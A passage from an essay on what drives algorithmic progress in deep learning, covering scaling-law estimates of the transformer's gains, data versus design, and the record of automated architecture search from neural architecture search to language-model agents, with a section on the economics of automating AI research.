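| Rotary signal for word position | the original sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a gated nonlinear function | GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | under 1.05 |

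These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four parts predicted a total gain of 3.55, but when the researchers reverted all four at once to imitate an early transformer, they measured a gain of only 1.33. They compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

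Moving from an LSTM, the gated recurrent network of the 1990s, to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times. Gundlach's team multiplied this by estimates from other papers of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was a gain of about 76 times, while the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues implies a total of about 22,000 times. This leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

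### Why a gain can grow with scale

A gain measured on a tiny model is a good guide to its value on a huge one only if the two designs improve at the same rate. Suppose two designs have the same loss above the irreducible floor at some budget, and that this loss falls with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06. After the budget has grown m-fold, the slower design needs a further factor g to keep up:

(gm)^(−0.05) = m^(−0.06), so g = m^0.2

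At the original budget g is 1, so the choice makes no difference. After a thousandfold increase in compute g is 4, and after a millionfold increase it is about 16. The better design became more valuable because people trained it with more compute, not because anyone improved it.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the imitation of an early one, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The changes to the transformer since 2017 had therefore hardly affected the exponent, but the gap between the transformer and the LSTM is large enough that the transformer's advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

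The researchers then extended these lines to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that budget, the move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, better balancing of model size and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else, including mixtures of experts, a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the combined gain, or 88% together with the rebalancing.

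*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that past progress mostly favoured large compute budgets, but the experiments don't support that much certainty. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extrapolated by more than five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed.

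The LSTM may also have done worse partly because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate for both and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but they say a more thorough search might improve its exponent. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs, so the direction of the result is fairly credible, but the factor of 352 is a rough guess.

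The gain from mixtures of experts may also grow with compute. Gundlach's team treated it as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one paper that found a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

An annual rate of algorithmic progress can be misleading if gains grow with scale, because the rate then depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, the methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold gain over the latter. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore report rapid progress for years even if nobody invented a new method in that time.

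Beam's developers try every proposed design change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They fit a scaling law to the existing design and calculate how much compute it would need to match the changed one. They accept a change only if it reliably saves compute at every size and doesn't harm stability or test results. This screens out changes that help only small models, but it would also reject a design that is worse at small sizes and overtakes the existing one at larger sizes.

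### Balancing model size and data

The 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing required no change to the network's architecture. Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. Under its rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text.

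In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute but a quarter of the data. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to small test models, uncounted parameters and a poorly chosen learning-rate schedule.

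So this part of the progress came from correcting a human mistake, which was hard to notice in small training runs. By Gundlach's formula, switching rules made almost no difference between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations but gave a gain of about a factor of 7 at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed the old rule and then adopted the new one, which the researchers can't confirm for many models.

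Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data is optimal only for a particular goal. It assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out, and leaves out the cost of running the finished model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work showing that a smaller model trained for longer can be the better choice if many people will use it. The developer has to make this choice, not gradient descent, because it depends on what the developer wants to pay for.

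### Does choosing data count as design?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) claims that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Based on his experience in the field, he sees few recent algorithmic improvements that had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, though this method also depends on good datasets.

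Patel, who interviewed Sutton, worked with Han to test this idea for pretraining. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), they took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of recipe and data. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Using 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

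Together, the newest data and recipe gave a 1.57-fold gain each year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold gain, so these gains overlapped too. The result also depends on the tests, because "better data" here partly means data that resembles them. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than an older set of web pages. The researchers suspect that such material does little for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

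The 12-to-3.7 split may not hold for large models. A small model can store little of its training data, so it benefits from careful selection. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same text dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The gain from filtering may therefore shrink with scale while the gain from architecture grows. Patel and Han also think that work on models helped most by making huge training runs possible, because it kept gradients stable and fit the computation into memory. Their small-scale measurements don't capture this benefit.

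Data is part of the training recipe, so people who see deep learning as a design space can count its selection as design. Brooks had already complained that researchers ignored the human work in their datasets. Counting selection as design is reasonable for the 2019 collection, which contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so thousands of people had in effect judged what was worth reading. For the 2025 collection, people still chose what counted as an improvement to a model, but a trained classifier selected the pages by predicting which ones would produce it.

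Supporters of the universal-learner view can answer that choosing what to teach isn't the same as redesigning the learner. A school can replace its textbooks without changing how its pupils' brains work. This answer is good if one broad collection of data prepares a model for many subjects, but weaker if every new skill needs its own specially built data. Companies do spend heavily on such data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning.

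### A few large inventions and many small ones

If Gundlach's extrapolation is roughly right, one architectural invention, the transformer, mattered enormously and many others mattered a little. Supporters of a universal learner can point out that the later changes to the transformer that Gundlach's team tested barely altered its scaling exponent. Once people had a design that scaled, most further improvement came from compute and data.

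They can also argue that even the transformer only saved time. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so growth by a factor of 352 takes a little over four years, and LSTMs might have reached the same loss that much later. This fits Gwern's view that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. But the delay would keep growing with scale, and investors might not have paid for the extra compute without the transformer's results. An LSTM with the same loss could also still be worse at looking things up in a long text.

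Supporters of the design-space view can reply that this accounting leaves out most of the design. Gundlach's team gave the LSTM a modern optimiser, carefully chosen initial weights and a forget gate biased towards remembering. They compared a good design with a better one, and didn't test the inventions that made the LSTM work. A badly designed deep network may stop improving long before it reaches the target, however much compute it gets, and the compute-equivalent gain is then undefined.

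The causes of the inventions are also hard to determine. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers found most of the inventions by trial and error, which was possible only because compute had become cheap. If so, compute deserves some of the credit given to design. But compute would have been less useful without the designs, so no calculation can divide the credit cleanly between them.

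The small inventions are encouraging for people who expect machines to do the designing, because a program can test a new nonlinear function or schedule with short runs that use little compute. Among the large ones, a search on tiny models would probably have picked out the transformer, which was already several times more efficient at that size, but it could easily have missed the Chinchilla rule, which made almost no difference at moderate compute budgets. Forethought argues that larger compute budgets make such discoveries easier, because even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If so, a machine with enough compute would recognise a great design more easily, but it would still have to come up with one to test.

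## What automated search has found

For decades, researchers have tried to make computers both propose and test network designs. The current wave of architecture search began at Google, when Zoph and Le trained one network to design others (*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Later systems need less computation and can change more of the design. To judge what they have found, we need to know what people decided before each search began and which designs the results were compared with.

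### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le's designer, which they called the controller, was a small LSTM that described an image network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picked the height and width of the patch that each output sees (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of feature maps (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers from which to take input. A computer trained the resulting network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. The controller then changed its own weights in the direction

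(R − b) ∇ log P

where R is a reward based on that accuracy, b is a running average of earlier results, and P is the probability that the controller had given to its choices. If a network did better than average, the controller became more likely to make the same choices again.

With 15 layers, each layer had 64 possible settings and there were 105 possible connections between layers, which makes about 5 × 10⁵⁸ different networks. But all of them were stacks of convolutions with ReLU and batch normalisation, because Zoph and Le had fixed those parts. They also let the search connect distant layers, because successful human designs, such as residual networks, used such shortcuts. When they removed the shortcuts from one of the discovered networks, its error rose from 5.5% to 8.0%.

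The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. It took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) and 28 days according to the survey *AutoML* (2019), so it used between about 270,000 and 540,000 chip-hours. The best network it found had an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 feature maps to every layer by hand, which brought the error down to 3.65%. With this change, the network roughly matched the best human designs. DenseNet, which people designed, had already reached 3.74% with 27 million weights, compared with 37 million in Zoph and Le's network, and a newer version of DenseNet had reached 3.46%.

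Zoph and Le also searched for a replacement for the LSTM. Their recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a collection of newspaper text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier design. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without further tuning, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.5 points. A year later, the transformer used no recurrent cells. The search could not have found the transformer, because the search space contained only recurrent cells.

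### Random search as a rival

Training every candidate separately took most of the computation. A later method, ENAS, made all the candidates share one set of weights and finished its search in about ten hours on one graphics chip, according to *AutoML*. But it was not clear how much the search method helped. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked architectures at random, trained each one briefly and continued training only the promising ones.

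Random search did about as well as ENAS. The best image network it found had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS, and its best text network had a perplexity of 56.4, compared with 56.3. DARTS, a method that chooses architectures by gradient descent, still did better, but by a smaller margin than in earlier comparisons. When Li and Talwalkar let their randomly chosen networks share weights too, they got the best result of any architecture search on the text benchmark.

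This can happen when enough of the networks in a search space are good. If 1% are good, 300 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers build their search spaces from parts that already work, so good networks are common in them, and the researchers have done most of the searching before the computer starts. Zoph and Le had found that their controller beat random search, but they used a different search space and didn't stop weak candidates early.

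Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018. None came with all the code, settings and random seeds needed to repeat the work exactly, so the early results of architecture search are hard to check.

### Starting from school mathematics

If the results of a search depend mostly on the search space, a fairer test of machine discovery is a space with much less human design. *AutoML-Zero* built programs from 65 operations of the kind taught in school, such as multiplying a vector by a number or taking a sine. The operations did not include layers or derivatives. Each candidate program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to change the memory after receiving the right answer.

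The search started with a population of empty programs. At each step it picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

In this space, only about one random program in 10 million could learn a straight-line rule as well as a handwritten one, and for slightly harder tasks the figure was as low as one in a trillion. At that rate, random search would need about 3 trillion attempts for a 95% chance of success. Evolution needs far fewer because it can build on programs that are only partly right. On tasks whose answers came from small neural networks, it produced a version of backpropagation, although the researchers had limited the search to the operations and program lengths that the known solution needs.

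They then lifted those limits and ran the search on 10,000 processors to find programs that could tell two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs apart. The best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The search had found that it helps to add noise to the inputs, rescale the gradient to a fixed length, and combine the weights from different stages of training. When they allowed only short training runs, all 30 repetitions of the search produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with three of 30 when training was longer.

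People already knew all of these techniques. The program still mislabelled 16% of photographs when choosing between two categories, while Zoph and Le's network mislabelled 3.65% when choosing among ten. AutoML-Zero's programs couldn't express a convolution, and evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. Searching the wide space produced real ideas, but the resulting program was much less accurate than the network found in the narrow space.

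### Small changes to the transformer

*Primer* (2021) searched for modifications to the transformer. Two of those it found produced most of the gain. The more effective one replaces ReLU with its square, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3. Gated functions such as SwiGLU multiply two different weighted sums together, and squared ReLU gets a similar effect by multiplying one sum by itself. The other modification adds a small convolution after the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, so each of these vectors also depends on neighbouring tokens.

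Both ideas are close to what people had already tried. Researchers had used this type of convolution elsewhere in transformers. Squared ReLU is easy to adopt because it takes one line of code, and Nvidia later used it in its Nemotron language models. In experiments by Tay's team, the more elaborate Evolved Transformer, also found by automated search, lost its advantage as models grew.

### ASI-Arch

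By 2023, researchers had begun to use language models to propose the designs. The best-known example is ASI-Arch. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation". The title of an earlier version of the paper compared ASI-Arch to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The COLM 2026 conference on language modelling has accepted the paper, according to AI Central's *Self-Improvement*.

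ASI-Arch looked for better forms of linear attention, which uses a memory of fixed size, as Mamba does. It started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory is a matrix S. When a token arrives with key k and value v, DeltaNet checks what the memory would have predicted for that key, Sk, and corrects part of the error:

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here β is between 0 and 1, and k has length 1. With β = 1, the memory returns exactly v the next time it receives the same key.

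One language-model agent picked a successful earlier design, read relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 papers by human researchers, and rewrote the layer's code. Other agents trained the new network, fixed bugs and analysed the results. The agents could write any code that met certain conditions, so nobody had to list the options in advance. The layer had to keep the same inputs and outputs, and the computation it needed could not grow with the square of the text's length, which excluded ordinary attention.

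The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, meaning they beat existing linear-attention designs in the team's own tests at that size. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Zoph and Le used.

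### How large was the improvement?

In the paper's headline result, the best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. These figures are correct, but the average combines eight tests that had guided the search with six that had not.

| Design | Source | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
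|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |

FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the tests used in the search but by only 0.25 on the new ones. We would expect this drop if some of the designs had won partly by luck. The five finalists together gained 0.29 points on the new tests, so the improvement probably isn't all luck, but the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

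Gated DeltaNet's scores suggest that a lead of 0.97 points isn't very secure. Gated DeltaNet is an improved version of DeltaNet, and the language model that judged candidates for ASI-Arch used it as its example of a ten out of ten. Yet it scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet on average. Most of that gap comes from a single test, BoolQ, where it scored 6.6 points lower, enough to move the average by almost half a point.

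Scores from the small models also predicted scores from the larger ones poorly. The design with the best test score at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at that size but by only 1.3 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.4 points at 20 million. A search that keeps only the top-scoring small models could easily discard the design that would score best at a larger size.

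Perplexity is a steadier measure because it averages over many thousands of predictions, and the result looks better on it. A fall from 17.00 to 15.77 means the loss is 2.7% lower. By the 2020 scaling law, DeltaNet would need about 1.6 times the compute to match that. But all five finalists train more slowly than DeltaNet, which could process 1.2 to 1.5 times as much text in the same time. That leaves a net gain of roughly 1.1 to 1.35 times. This estimate is rough, and engineers might be able to speed up the new layers. By the same calculation, Mamba2 has no net gain over DeltaNet.

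The designs combine familiar parts. They send information along several paths, such as a short convolution and DeltaNet's memory, and use gates to decide how much each path contributes. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the origins of the ideas in the 105 designs. It attributed 49% to the human papers, 45% to the system's own earlier experiments and 7% to original thinking. These percentages are only one model's estimates, but they are consistent with the finding that the best designs relied more on gates and convolutions than on exotic ideas.

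The system turned the patterns in its best designs into general rules. Applying these rules to three other human-designed architectures raised their average scores by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. In a shorter test, the search did just as well when a language model had compiled the collection of human-written papers.

The same group's next system, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), extends the search to training data and learning algorithms and starts with a similar collection of papers. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports the same scores for it, 0.97 and 0.34, so it is not independent confirmation. The article quotes the researcher Xu Weixian as saying that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans".

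### A team of 16 agents

A newer study, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), fixes several of these problems. It gives every design the same training compute, so slower designs have to learn from fewer tokens. It also sets a harder target, Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 human design that controls erasing and writing separately.

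Their team consisted of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra. Each had a written profile of a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes. A formula chose which agent would propose the next experiment, favoring agents that had succeeded before and agents that had had few turns. Over 80 turns, the team trained 63 models with about 150 million parameters each.

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single vector alongside DeltaNet's matrix. The matrix's output depends on the query, while the vector adds the same term to every output, like the constant a in y = a + bx. The matrix and vector predict the next value together and share the correction when the prediction is wrong.

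Suppose the vector and matrix memories both start at zero, the correct value is 6, and each update corrects half of the remaining error. Updating the vector first moves it to 3 and the matrix to 1.5, while updating the matrix first reverses those amounts. The order therefore determines how much of what the network learns from one token affects its answers to unrelated queries. One agent had tried updating the matrix first, which improved perplexity but made retrieval worse. Another agent used that failure to argue for the opposite order, which worked better. This process is close to what Steve Byrnes described as ordinary engineering.

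Liu and colleagues then trained the design with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Design | Training tokens | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Common sense | Finding planted facts | Finding facts in real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 billion | 16.27 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 billion | 16.05 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2 billion | 16.05 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
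| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.2 billion | 15.74 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

The agents' design came first in every column, which is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's result because the compute was equal. But its lead in retrieval almost disappeared. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2 by 21 points on the simplified retrieval test that guided the search. On the full test of finding planted facts, it won by 4 points at the same size and by 0.4 at 1.3 billion parameters. Its lead in perplexity shrank less, from 3% to 2%. By the 2020 scaling law, a 2% lead here corresponds to about 14% more compute.

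Liu and colleagues also tested how they had organised the team of agents. The full system's best design beat the baseline by 1.04 on their combined score, compared with 0.54 without the profiles of different fields and 0.56 without private notes. These comparisons use one run of each version, so luck may explain some of the difference. People also set the agents' goals, and the choice of goal mattered. When the agents had to improve only language modelling, they found a design that was much better on one text dataset and worse on everything else.

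### AlphaEvolve and exact scores

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies a similar method to programs of any kind. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to vary the better ones and scores the results automatically (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). People supply the instructions, a first version of the code and the scoring program (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

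AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's running time. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48 for complex numbers. The saving compounds when a computer splits a large matrix into blocks and repeats the method inside each block. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known method for 38 of them and improving on it for 14.

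A computer can check exactly whether a matrix multiplication method gives the right product and count its multiplications, so no method can score well by luck. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that searches for limits on how fast the number of operations in matrix multiplication grows with matrix size. Each version took about five hours to run on one graphics chip, and the researchers checked the final answer with exact fractions. No equivalent proof exists for a new neural network architecture, so researchers can only train it, measure its performance with some error, and hope that the result also holds for larger models.

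DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini, a frontier model, by about 1%. AlphaEvolve did this by speeding up a routine used in training, without redesigning the network.

### Autoresearch and the speedruns

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the same idea to an entire training program. His tool, autoresearch, gives a coding agent a small language model's training code and a text file of instructions. The agent repeatedly changes the code, trains the model for up to five minutes and keeps the change if the loss on new text has fallen.

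Karpathy ran autoresearch on nanochat, a project he had already tuned by hand. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* reports that in one 12-hour session, the agent made 110 changes and reduced the loss from 0.862415 to 0.858039, or about half a percent. In a two-day session, 20 of about 700 experiments produced improvements, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. When Karpathy added these improvements to a model twice as deep, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

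The improvement therefore carried over to a somewhat larger model. But adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, notes that some gains from one session didn't appear in the next, and quotes Karpathy: "These things are fragile." Running hundreds of experiments on the same test text also makes it more likely that a change will score better by chance. The earlier calculation about choosing among 100 million models doesn't fully remove this worry, because it assumed that nobody had used the test results to design the candidates.

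The discoveries were mostly corrections to a known design. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and a set of weights with no guard against overfitting. Such corrections are useful in code that an expert has already tuned. Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies have used for years. The loop is similar, but one difference is that a language model can notice a missing factor, while the older methods could only adjust factors that someone had listed.

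Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. For each of 19 records, an agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement. The best agents struggled even with detailed hints about what people had done. Less than a year later, Karpathy's agent was finding improvements to a similar program without being told what they were.

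The agent accounts for only a small share of the progress. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and people, helped by better chips, had reduced this to $48 before the agent saved another 11%. But the agent took two days to do this, compared with seven years for the earlier reductions.

### Human ideas mostly fail too

Supporters of automated search can reply that these tests are harsher than those applied to human designs. Most human proposals also bring small gains, or none that last. In Liu's comparison, Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse than its predecessor on common sense and on finding facts in real text. In Tay's experiments, most of the human-designed alternatives to the transformer fell further behind as the models grew. The transformer's inventors tried many variants too. Karpathy's agents failed 97% of the time, which may be no worse than the failure rate of a good research group.

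Automated search is better judged by comparing its successes with human ones than by its failures. The gains estimated above, from about 1.1 to 1.35 times, are similar to what Gundlach's team measured for some human improvements, such as 1.17 times for SwiGLU and 1.44 times for rotary position embeddings. So automated search can now produce improvements about as large as ordinary human ones, at least in small models.

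Automated search has not produced an advance comparable to the transformer, which improved on the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 even in Gundlach's small models. The architectures these searches found rearranged gates, convolutions and known types of memory, and none was new in kind. The extra vector in Context-First DeltaNet builds on an earlier human paper. Outside architecture, learned update rules such as DiscoRL are arguably more novel, because the agents ended up predicting quantities that nobody had specified.

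The lack of a great discovery is weak evidence about what machines can do, because the record is so short. If one idea in 10,000 were as good as the transformer, a search that tried 1,773 ideas would have only a 16% chance of including one. The people who ran these searches also limited what they could find. For example, ASI-Arch's rules excluded ordinary attention.

There is also little evidence on how these designs perform at larger scales. The largest model tested in these language-model searches had 1.3 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had about 135 times as many in 2020. Companies have adopted search findings that are simple or can be checked exactly, such as squared ReLU and the faster Gemini routine. But none of the papers on agent-designed linear attention reports that a company has used its architecture in a frontier model. Companies keep many of their designs secret, so outsiders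 might not know if one had.

It will also be hard to recognise an original idea from a language model. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs, so we know that it produced backpropagation without copying it. If a language model proposed the transformer today, that wouldn't show it could have invented the design, because its training data already describes it. A cleaner test would be to train a capable model only on text from before 2017, give it a large budget for experiments, and see whether it invents the transformer.

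## What the dispute implies for automating machine-learning research

AI companies already plan to hand much of the search for better designs to their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as its target date for an automated AI researcher. This would be a research agent, a language model with tools that proposes, codes, runs and interprets machine-learning experiments. How much such agents could speed up progress depends partly on how much design work is left and how much of it is thinking rather than waiting for experiments to finish.

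### How much is left to design

If the transformer and its usual training recipe are already close to a universal learner, even a brilliant AI will find little to improve in model design. Progress will come mainly from larger training runs and more varied data, so its pace will depend on the supply of chips, power and money. Agents could still build datasets and speed up the software, but there is a limit to how much faster it can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, gives the example of a routine that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, which nobody can make more than twice as fast.

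If good designs are rare, the search is harder to automate but worth more. Suppose a laboratory has an amount of compute K for experiments, each test of an idea costs c, and a fraction p of the ideas it tests are major advances. It can then expect

discoveries = pK / c

If one idea in 10,000 is a major advance and each test takes 10 chip-hours, a discovery takes 100,000 chip-hours on average. An agent that only produces ideas faster doesn't lower that figure, because the laboratory doesn't have the compute to test the extra ideas. An agent whose chosen ideas are ten times as likely to be major advances lowers it to 10,000 chip-hours. An agent that finds a way to test ideas with a tenth of the compute saves just as much, as long as the results carry over to large models. On the design-space view, an automated researcher is therefore valuable mostly for its judgement.

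People who expect machines to design learners also describe a feedback loop in which a better agent makes more discoveries, and those discoveries go into building a better agent. The loop could speed up progress a great deal, but it could also fizzle out if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

### The learner and the trained model

The dispute is easy to misapply to research agents, because it is about deep learning as a method of learning, and an agent is one finished product of that method. Gradient descent set the agent's weights earlier, largely by training it on text and code that people wrote, including research papers. When the agent works on a new architecture, it applies what it learned about machine learning, much as a chess network applies what it learned about chess, and gradient descent isn't searching the space of architectures.

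Byrnes argues that a million week-long training runs would take 19,000 years. This argument applies to a search that can judge an idea only by training a network, such as the controller that Zoph and Le built in 2016. An agent can reject many ideas without training anything. For example, if someone proposes a stack of 100 layers with logistic functions, the agent can calculate that the gradient will vanish and suggest residual connections.

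Deep learning could fall far short of a universal learner and still produce a good AI researcher, because machine-learning research is only one domain and people have written a lot about it. The agent might even invent a successor that learns in a completely different way. Deep learning could also be extremely general while agents remained poor researchers because they learned the wrong things in training. For example, published papers mostly describe finished work and contain much less about the many decisions to continue with an idea or drop it.

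Practice could fill some of this gap, since reinforcement learning can improve a model at tasks that a computer can score easily, such as making a program pass its tests or a training run go faster. Nobody has an easy way to score whether a research question was worth asking. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with problems whose solutions take few resources to verify, such as running finished models efficiently, than with architectures, which take many. If so, the work that matters most on the design-space view is also some of the hardest to automate.

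### A hundred times the researchers

Suppose agents do become as good as human researchers, and a company runs 100 times as many of them as it now has staff. It still has the same number of chips for experiments. Economists model this kind of situation with a formula such as

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is labour (human or artificial) and K is compute for experiments, with all three starting at 1. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Researchers often instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0 if the inputs can't replace each other at all.

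| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | near 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

At ρ = −1, even infinite labour would only double output, and researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. At ρ = 0.5, researchers can use good judgement to substitute labour for compute, for example by catching bugs before a run starts or designing a small experiment to answer a question that would otherwise need a large one.

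The equal weights of one half are also a guess. When ρ is close to 0, the weight on labour should roughly equal its share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this share at 0.7, based on data for research and development in general. With that weight, 100 times the labour would produce 25 times the output. But AI laboratories spend unusually heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and with a weight of one third, output would be only 4.6 times as large. Both calculations assume that ρ stays near 0 over a hundredfold change in labour, which nobody has observed.

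Running coding agents also takes compute. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used to run these agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Running more agents leaves less compute for experiments unless the company buys more.

### Attempts to measure the substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of how well labour and compute replace each other in frontier AI research. They based it on how companies respond to changes in the relative prices of the two. If companies shift heavily towards whichever input has become cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes.

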